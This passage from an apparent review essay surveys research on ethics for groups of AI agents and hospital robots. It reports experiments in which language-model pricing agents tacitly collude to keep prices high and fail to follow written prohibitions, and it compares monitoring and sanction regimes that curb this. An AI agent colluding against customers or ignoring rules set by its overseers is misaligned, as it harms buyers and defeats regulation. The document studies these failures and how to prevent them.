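This doesn't fully match the results from pairs and groups of three. Most single models in the MAEBE tests were reluctant to accept instrumental harm, so a group that exaggerated their views would become more reluctant. But Keshmirian and colleagues found that most groups became less reluctant. Both experiments show that a group can differ from its members, but they don't establish a general direction for the difference.

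Majority voting could cause some exaggeration without any new moral reasoning, because it moves a group's rate of accepting an action further from 50% than a single member's. Suppose one copy of a model accepts a harmful action in 60% of runs. If three copies decide independently and then adopt the majority view, they accept it in 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of runs. If one copy accepts it in only 40% of runs, the majority does so in 35.2%.

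Erisken and colleagues also tested a supervisor agent that messaged the other agents one at a time and guided them toward a consensus. When an OpenAI model was the supervisor, the other agents' reasoning didn't consistently shift toward the pattern seen in groups made up only of that model. The researchers used another language model to classify the agents' explanations. Peer pressure was a common stated reason for changing an answer, but the stated reasons may not be what caused the changes.

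The main weakness of these tests is that the models' answers depended heavily on wording. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, so that a consistent model would receive the same score. But the scores for instrumental harm changed a lot for most models, and some crossed the neutral point. If rewording a question can reverse a single model's answer, it is difficult to say what moral view the group departed from.

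### Sellers that keep prices high

Sara Fish and two co-authors began the work on pricing by language-model agents with a paper that first circulated in 2024. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each set its own price and could see what both had charged before, but they couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to collude.

Interpreting the results requires two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The *monopoly price* is what one owner of both sellers would charge to maximise their total profit. The GPT-4 agents ended up above the competitive price. They charged most when the prompt warned them against actions that undermine profitability, and less when it mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Fish and her co-authors also went back to an earlier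 round, replaced an agent's notes with concerns about starting a price war, and reran the market from there. The agent then charged more, which suggests that concerns about retaliation in the agents' notes helped keep prices high.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones can behave in a similar way. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1. In units where the product costs 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Garra measured collusion with an index:

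Δ = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With the prompt that had led GPT-4 to charge most, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 0.57. Garra then compared three ways to bring prices down:

| What changed | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
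| A warning in each prompt that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| A penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The index in the last row uses a lower competitive price, about 1.38, because a third seller makes the market more competitive.

The penalty depended on how far prices exceeded the competitive level and how long the overcharging had lasted. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only that their profits were lower, so they didn't need to understand the rule or even know it existed. Supporters of the policy position would hope for this, and it resembles the case of the courier's robot, which learns to avoid a corridor simply because porters keep delaying it.

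The ranking is tentative because each row has only seven runs and all of them use one model. The main significance tests also compare the two prompts under each rule, not the rules with each other. The penalty depends on knowing the competitive price, which Garra could calculate because the simulation had a known demand formula. A real regulator would have to estimate that price, and if the estimate were 10% too high, sellers could charge about 1.62 without penalty, a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

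### Changing the market or changing the prompt

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much collusion depends on the sellers being alike. Its main agents were copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with ten runs for each arrangement. Two sellers instructed to value future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. The difference fell to 10% when one seller was told to consider only the current round, and to 7% when one could no longer see the other's past prices.

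The last result is useful to market designers because a rule about who may see whose data removed most of the price increase without any instruction against collusion. Diversity among the agents helped less reliably. A language model paired with a much simpler learning program stayed close to competitive prices, but two language models of different sizes charged 21% more than the competitive price. The larger one set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow it.

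Going from two sellers to three made collusion worse, but adding a fourth and fifth reduced it. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four, and 3% with five. In Garra's market, a third seller ended collusion, probably because that seller picked its prices at random and couldn't learn to keep them high. A policy that merely required three sellers would therefore have opposite effects in the two simulations.

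Keppo and colleagues also found evidence that instructions to each agent can work. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, run five times for each condition, two patient sellers with no instruction against collusion charged an average of 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. With a simple instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04, or 29% below the competitive price.

That is a very large effect, but it isn't ordinary competition, because at prices that low either seller could earn more by raising its own. The agents avoided collusion by giving up profit, which a firm might not tolerate for long. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no reason to add such an instruction, and that regulators may be unable to verify that they have. This makes a rule in the prompt hard to enforce across companies, even though it is easy to write.

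### Fines against a written prohibition

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of rule most directly. In its market, two firms repeatedly choose how much of two goods to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market so that each makes mostly one good. Whether a firm's specialisation divides the market depends on what the other firm makes, so market division is a collective predicate, like the free corridor.

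They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of copies and three mixed pairs. Each of the six pairs played 15 times under each of three arrangements:

- no rule against collusion;
- a written prohibition in each firm's prompt;
- a public system of warnings, fines and suspensions, which a separate program applied when output figures suggested collusion.

Each run received a grade from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how specialised the firms were and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with a competitive market.

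| | No rule | Written prohibition | Warnings, fines and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, two copies of Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average grade, two copies of GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The prohibition made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced the average grade for all six pairs. If sanctions had no effect and each pair were equally likely to get better or worse, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 of 64 cases). Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of copies.

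The system worked by making collusion unprofitable. As with the fine for using corridor 2, the chance of a sanction multiplied by its expected cost has to at least match what a firm gains by breaking the rule. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to all of it, and firms could earn credits for returning to competitive behaviour. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended a firm only 12 times. It acted in 81 of the runs, so firms usually did something that looked like collusion before being corrected.

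The design of this comparison favours sanctions. Before the main experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested different versions of the sanction system and kept the one that worked best, while the prohibition was a single fixed text. The firms under sanctions also received a notice in their prompts every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, so better information may explain part of the improvement. A fairer test would give the other firms equally detailed notices without the fines.

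The grades used to measure success also depend on specialisation and concentration, the same two things the program looked for and the sanctions punish. If each firm made half the monopoly quantity of both goods, customers would pay the monopoly price, but the run would get the lowest grade because neither firm would be specialised or dominant. The program has other signals that might catch this, but if they failed, the grade wouldn't show it. Total profits did fall by about 16%, which suggests a real change, although some of the fall may be due to the fines.

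### Why the same instruction can succeed and fail

GPT-5 Mini obeyed an instruction against collusion in one market but not in the other. The prompts differed and each result comes from few runs, so the contrast may be partly accidental. The task may also matter, because a seller can stop charging high prices by cutting its own price, which gives its rival a reason to follow, while a firm trying to stop dividing a market has less control.

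Suppose firm 1 makes 80 units of good X and 5 of good Y, and firm 2 does the reverse. If firm 1 obeys the prohibition by switching to 40 of each, it is no longer specialised, but it still dominates X, making 40 of the 45 units (89%), because firm 2 makes only 5. Both firms have to change for the division to disappear, much as Regan's two agents have to push their buttons together. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by giving the same models the same prohibition in both markets and varying how much one agent can achieve alone.

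The success of sanctions may not carry over to other settings either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that a similar system could govern auctions or online forums once somebody replaces the signals it monitors. So far they have tested their system on two firms that can't exchange messages, sign contracts or leave the market. It might not detect collusion among a hundred firms, or among firms that can talk privately.

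### Tracing violations to particular agents

Larger groups bring back the problem of many hands. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system that records what agents do, raises an alarm when violations become more common, estimates how much each agent contributed, and then intervenes. It can reduce the rewards of the agents most responsible or *patch* those agents by altering their strategies directly.

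Alqithami tested this in 87,480 simulated runs, mostly with 10 to 100 agents. The agents were programs that learn from rewards and are simpler than language models. In one game they shared a limited resource, and in another they contributed to a common fund. Violations fell in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, compared with the same agents without the system, with a median reduction of 11.9%. In one example with ten agents, the violation rate fell from 52% to 41%. When a tenth of the agents were deliberately disruptive, the system usually ranked one of the disruptive agents as most responsible.

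The effect was modest, and it shrank to 1.5% in a test with 500 well-behaved agents. Almost all of it came from patching. In the example with ten agents, reducing rewards alone left the violation rate at 52%, so the approach that worked on firms run by language models had no effect here. Patching requires access to the agents' programs, which the hospital might have for its own robots but not for a courier's robots. In some settings, the intervention also made the distribution of the resource less equal.

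Alqithami also tested a much simpler rule, a fixed limit that prevented any agent from taking too much. It did better, eliminating violations and slightly increasing total welfare. The limit worked because the norm in this game concerned each agent's own share. The system allows norms about joint actions, but in both games an agent could comply whatever the others did. These policies were decomposable, unlike the hospital's, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would handle two robots that are each free to use either corridor.

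## Where the content of a policy comes from and whether it amounts to an ethics

The fixed limit in that game worked because somebody had already decided how much was too much, just as somebody decided that the hospital should keep a corridor free. Two robots with two corridors have four joint actions, which form 2⁴ = 16 sets, so the hospital could have written any of 16 policies about a single crossing. One of them is {(1,2), (2,1)}, under which the robots must block the wing every time. It is as precise as the hospital's actual policy, an inspector could check it from the same logs, and locks on the doors could enforce it equally well. The hospital could also write a policy for whole days under which patients of one religion always get their medicine last.

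Critics can therefore object that a policy has no moral content of its own. On this view, someone first judges that a blocked wing is bad, and the policy merely records that judgement. The threshold account of morality has the same gap, since people have to set the tolerance. The objection also applies to rules for single agents, because a list of what robot A may do can be just as wicked. It therefore gives no reason to prefer individual rules to policies on joint behaviour, but defenders of policies still have to explain where the content comes from.

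### Constraints without a moral standard

Knoks and Slavkovik make a related objection to a program that Ritesh Noothigattu and others built in 2019 to play Pac-Man. Players earn points by eating dots, and sometimes by eating ghosts. Noothigattu's team trained one strategy to score as many points as possible and another to avoid eating ghosts, using demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted. A third component switched between the two during play, and Pac-Man did well without eating ghosts.

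Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the second strategy moral. They argue that its rewards mixed penalties for eating ghosts with ordinary rewards for winning, so nothing in the system represented what was morally good separately from what was good for the player. They think a learning agent needs a separate reward function for morality before moral terms can apply to it.

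That requirement doesn't exclude wicked standards. Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss "Cake or Death", an example from 2016 in which a program isn't told whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them. Baking scores 1 if baking is right, and killing scores 3 if killing is right. They count it as a strength that this system has a distinct moral standard, though they find the standard very odd. Their criterion determines whether moral words apply to a system, and a system can meet it even if its standard ranks killing three people as the best action.

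Knoks and Slavkovik's argument concerns single learning agents, and they explicitly set aside systems like the hospital's. Researchers who study norms in multi-agent systems often stipulate that certain norms are moral and call behaviour moral if it complies with them. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that this approach gives clear criteria, but they doubt that it matches what philosophers mean by morality.

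Their account of explanation shows more precisely what a policy lacks. If someone asks why (1,2) is wrong, a good answer gives a reason, for example that a patient has to reach surgery. If they then ask why that counts as a reason, the answer has to come from a moral theory. A utilitarian might mention suffering, and a Kantian respect for the patient's dignity. The set {(1,1), (2,2)} contains only the verdicts. A defender of policies can admit this and look for a theory that supplies the reasons.

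### Rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The hospital could compare its 16 policies by their results, estimating how long patients would wait for deliveries and how often a stretcher would get stuck. The policy of always blocking the wing would do very badly by these measures. But the comparison depends on what the hospital counts as a good result, and if it counted only meals delivered per hour, that policy might rank first.

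Rule consequentialists usually consider the acceptance of a rule and not just compliance with it, because teaching a rule takes effort and people make mistakes. Suppose the robots save a minute by taking different corridors whenever no stretcher is due. Porters told to split up "unless a stretcher is due" would sometimes forget to check the schedule, so the hospital might do better to teach them the simpler rule of always using the same corridor. Robots connected to the schedule wouldn't forget, and they could easily follow forty more exceptions.

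This makes an old objection to the theory more serious. If every exception that improves the results belongs in the rule, the rule ends up requiring agents to do whatever has the best results, and it is no longer clear why anyone needed rules. When each agent follows such a rule separately, the agents face the same problem as Whiff and Poof, who can both act rightly and still produce the worse outcome. A joint policy would become Parfit's standard that agents together produce the best outcome they could. That avoids Whiff and Poof's problem but gives the hospital's engineers nothing simple to check.

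### Kant's universal-law test

A *maxim* has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". It passes Kant's test if an agent could act on it while willing that everyone act on it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns the test into a logic that a computer could use. In this version, which is much like Hooker and Kim's generalization principle, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

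In his main example, Karli wants money to travel and plans to get it by falsely promising to repay Jan. The proof runs as follows:

1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to get it.
2. Someone else also wants travel money, so there are false promises in that world.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so in that world nobody believes them.
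4. A promise that nobody believes doesn't produce any money.
5. But Karli also wills to act on her maxim, which means she takes her promise to be a way of getting money.
6. She therefore wills that her promise will work and that it won't, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

The proof has no premise that lying is wrong, so the approach is an attractive answer to the charge that policies only record earlier moral judgements. However, step 3 is much too strong. If one false promise destroys all trust, Karli's own promise produces the contradiction, and the proof doesn't need the assumption that anyone else copies her. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

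The test also has trouble ruling out policies that harm outsiders. Suppose a robot's maxim is "I will use whichever corridor the other robot isn't using, to avoid waiting behind it." If both robots do this, neither has to wait, so the maxim achieves its purpose even though the stretcher is stuck. Olson can derive a duty to help others from the fact that every human agent needs help to stay alive. That might give a porter a reason to leave room for a stretcher, since he may need one himself someday, but a robot never will. A policy of serving one religion last to save time also seems to pass, because it would still save time if every hospital adopted it.

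Olson also discusses the problem that the result depends on how someone describes the action. In his example, a job applicant murders a rival. The maxim fails if the applicant describes the act as murder, but it may pass if he describes it as destroying a collection of cells. Choosing the right description probably takes some moral judgement, so people still have to supply some morality, though the logic reduces how much.

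### What the affected parties could accept

Contractualists ask which rules the affected parties could agree to under fair conditions. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) defends a version based on John Rawls's political philosophy and calls it contractarianism. He thinks morality developed to make self-interested organisms cooperate, and that some moral theories solve the problem of cooperation objectively better than others, much as some bridges are better than others.

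Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they know general facts about human beings but not who they will be. Leben argues that they would choose *maximin*, the principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, because any of them could be that person. Nobody behind the veil would agree to serve one religion last, because they might belong to it. Leben compares people's shares of *primary goods*, such as life, health, opportunity and essential resources, which everyone needs whatever else they want.

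Maximin doesn't require equality. In the earlier comparison, patients in both wards waited 8 minutes for medicine if the robots switched corridors every other day. Suppose a new timetable would reduce the wait to 3 minutes in the east ward and 7 in the west. Someone who wanted to minimise disparity would keep the old timetable, but maximin favours the new one because the worse-off ward would wait 7 minutes instead of 8.

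Maximin is hard to accept when a small gain for one person makes many others much worse off. Suppose a change would cut the longest wait from 10 minutes to 9 but raise the wait of 200 other patients from 2 minutes to 8. If health depends only on waiting, maximin favours the change. Yet someone with an equal chance of being any of the 201 patients would expect to wait about 8 minutes after the change and about 2 without it. The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that people behind the veil would care about this average.

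### What survives when nobody adopts the rule

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out that moral theories assume a full moral agent, and recommends examining how each theory changes when the agent is a lesser one. This matters here because all three theories offer ways to assess general rules, but their defenders developed them for people who could adopt those rules, and a robot on a fixed timetable does not adopt any.

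Rule consequentialism can still be applied by comparing what happens when the system runs under different policies. The comparison can leave out the effort of persuading people to accept a rule, except where the system includes porters. Less of Kant's test carries over, because the robot has no purpose and therefore no maxim. But the hospital does have a purpose, and it can ask whether a rule would defeat its own purpose if every operator used it. For example, a rule that robots reserve a corridor an hour early to avoid waiting might work for one fleet, but if every fleet did this, they would all be waiting for each other's reservations to end.

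Leben's version of contractualism loses the least when ethics rests on system-wide policies. His contract is hypothetical, so the parties don't have to be able to understand it. They only need interests, which is why he includes young children and animals but not laptops or cars. The patients therefore count as parties, while the robots are only the means of carrying out the agreement. In a human community, the people who benefit from a rule are mostly the ones who have to keep it, which gives them a reason to do so. The robots have no such reason, so the hospital has to use programming or locks to make them comply.

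Leben applies maximin to the decisions of individual machines. If the hospital instead applies it to pairs of moves when a stretcher is due, maximin selects (1,1) and (2,2), which is the original policy. The policy then has a moral reason, but that reason comes from the contract, so it seems more accurate to call the policy a product of an ethics than an ethics itself.

### Combining many people's judgements

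People who disagree about moral theories might still agree on a procedure for choosing policies. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that a machine can make ethical decisions without knowing the true principles if it combines people's opinions. Their system has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, such as two ways a self-driving car could crash.
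2. A program uses each person's answers to learn a model of that person's preferences, which also covers outcomes the person never saw.
3. The program combines these models into one summary of everyone's preferences.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary predicts.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" used more than 18 million comparisons that 1.3 million people made on a website called Moral Machine. A self-driving car facing an ethical dilemma would use the vote only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle the matter.

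Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under two standard statistical models of preferences, the choice doesn't matter among rules that treat voters alike, treat outcomes alike and never penalise an outcome for gaining support. In these models, each outcome has a typical value, and individual judgements vary randomly around it. All such rules accept the outcome with the highest typical value as a winner. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this approach to comparisons based on majorities. It also warns that such a system must not reward people for lying about their preferences or voting several times.

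A vote can remove one person's unusual mistakes, but it keeps the mistakes that most people share. Leben makes this point about machines that learn from human judgements, noting that many societies have approved of slavery and torture. People's answers can also depend on their own position. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* reports that Moral Machine participants generally wanted cars to make sacrifices to save more lives, but more of them wanted other people's cars to kill a passenger to do this than wanted their own cars to. A vote counts this preference, although a veil of ignorance would rule it out.

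In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) share the worry that combining preferences may lead to outcomes that follow no ethical principles. They ask whether designers could represent the principles as the preferences of an extra, "dummy" voter. In a hospital committee of five, four members could outvote the dummy voter even if the fifth member sided with it. Greene and colleagues propose instead to "fuse" preferences with values and principles. Some principles would be hard constraints that no preference can override. When the outcome is uncertain, the system would limit the risk of violating them.

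A hard constraint could stop a majority from serving members of one religion last. But the proposal is only a research plan, and somebody still has to choose the constraints. The framework in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) leaves a similar gap. It describes how trust, security, safety and privacy should affect a group's decisions, but not how the group should combine conflicting ethical views.

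### When voting produces an inconsistent policy

Voting can also fail to produce any policy at all. Suppose a doctor, a porter and a patient representative are deciding whether a robot may use the second corridor while another robot is in the first. They agree that only urgent deliveries could justify this, and they vote on three questions:

| | Is medicine urgent? | May urgent deliveries use the second corridor? | May medicine use the second corridor? |
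|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Porter | Yes | No | No |
| Patient representative | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers conflict. When B is in corridor 1 and A arrives at corridor 2 with medicine, the majority's answers to the first two questions permit (2,1), while its answer to the third forbids it. No policy can both include and exclude the same pair of moves. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent results on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats voters equally, and decides each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone.

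The hospital could vote only on the two premises and deduce the conclusion, like the earlier committee that voted separately on the sensors, the doors and the map. It would then let medicine through, although two of the three voters oppose this. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would forbid medicine deliveries through the second corridor, but it couldn't give a shared reason, because the porter objects to using that corridor even for urgent deliveries, while the patient representative objects to calling medicine urgent. Given what Knoks and Slavkovik expect of a moral explanation, voting on the premises is better if the hospital wants a policy it can explain.

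The system based on Moral Machine avoids this paradox because people compare whole outcomes and don't vote on connected premises. It also avoids cycles, in which one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Real majorities can form such cycles, but the summary gives each outcome a single typical value, so it always produces a consistent ranking.

### Agreement among the agents

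If the agents could agree on a policy themselves, nobody would need to design one or vote on it. Nallur and Collier propose a tournament in which agents play a series of games, for example 100 rounds of one and then 100 of another. The agents can predict the consequences of their actions and recognise each other from earlier games. Between games, they propose rules of behaviour, which others can accept or reject. The rules that survive among a majority of agents become the ethics of that group.

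Nallur and Collier take human morality as their model, which they think people developed through repeated dealings with each other. Game theorists have shown that cooperation can be stable if the players expect to meet again and can easily monitor each other. Unlike the robots on timetables, these agents would adopt their rules in some sense, since they propose and accept them. Nallur and Collier assume that an agent never breaks a code it has agreed to. They report no results, so it is unknown what codes the tournament would produce.

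Nallur and Collier say that each agent's negotiating strength affects the outcome, so a negotiated code may favour agents that can do without a deal. Such a code also need not benefit anyone outside the negotiation. Two sellers could agree to keep prices high, and the agreement could last for years because it suits both of them, even though the customers who pay for it have no part in the negotiation. In the hospital, robots rewarded for fast deliveries might agree to use separate corridors.

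Nallur and Collier recognise that a stable code might not be "palatable to human beings" and suggest defining in advance which codes the agents may not adopt. This would probably help, but it brings back the designer's moral judgement, which their approach was meant to avoid.

### Who may set a policy, and who may change it

All these procedures require somebody to decide who takes part. In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues answer this for online systems that people and programs use together. They distinguish the owner who commissions the system, the engineers who build it, and its users. In their example, a website that sells train tickets, the railway company is the owner, and the users are passengers and the software of travel agencies. The owner's values take priority when the company launches the site, the users' values when it evaluates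 and updates the site, and the owner's again when it releases a new version.

Noriega and colleagues also recognise indirect stakeholders, such as banks and people who live in the cities the trains serve. They think designers should consider the effects on people who don't use the system, but indirect stakeholders don't take part in decisions. That may be reasonable for train tickets, but in the hospital it would exclude the patient on the stretcher from decisions, because the patient doesn't use the delivery robots.

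The hospital can claim a right to set the policy because it owns the building and is accountable for what happens there. But ownership more easily justifies deciding which corridor a robot takes than deciding whose wait matters less. Suppose some patients want the robots to record video in case of accidents, and others object to being filmed when they are ill. The wing can't follow both policies, and while a shop could tell unhappy customers to go elsewhere, an emergency patient may have had no choice of hospital. The hospital therefore needs a procedure that even the patients who lose have reason to accept. It could give patients a vote on the policy, publish its reasons, and exempt some protections, such as equal treatment of religions, from any vote. These measures don't guarantee a good policy, but they give patients more reason to accept it than the hospital's ownership of the robots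 does.

The procedure also has to allow for mistakes. As *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* reports, Pagallo argues that a society of agents needs *primary rules* for conduct and *secondary rules* for creating, changing and abolishing the primary ones. "Keep one corridor free" is a primary rule. A secondary rule might let the safety officer suspend it for a day but require the agreement of staff and patient representatives for a permanent change. People could misuse the power to change rules, so someone should review the changes. Patients who think the secondary rules are unfair also need a way to complain to a body outside the hospital, such as a regulator or a court.

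The possibility of revision supports the critics' original objection. When people change a policy because it was unjust, they must be judging it by some standard other than the policy. If ethics were only compliance with the current policy, nobody could have a moral reason to change it.

Changing a policy on joint behaviour also takes more care than changing a rule for one agent. Robots that switch corridors at different times can block the wing, as in the case of the lost notice. The safest secondary rule would keep both robots out of the wing until each had shown it was using the new version.
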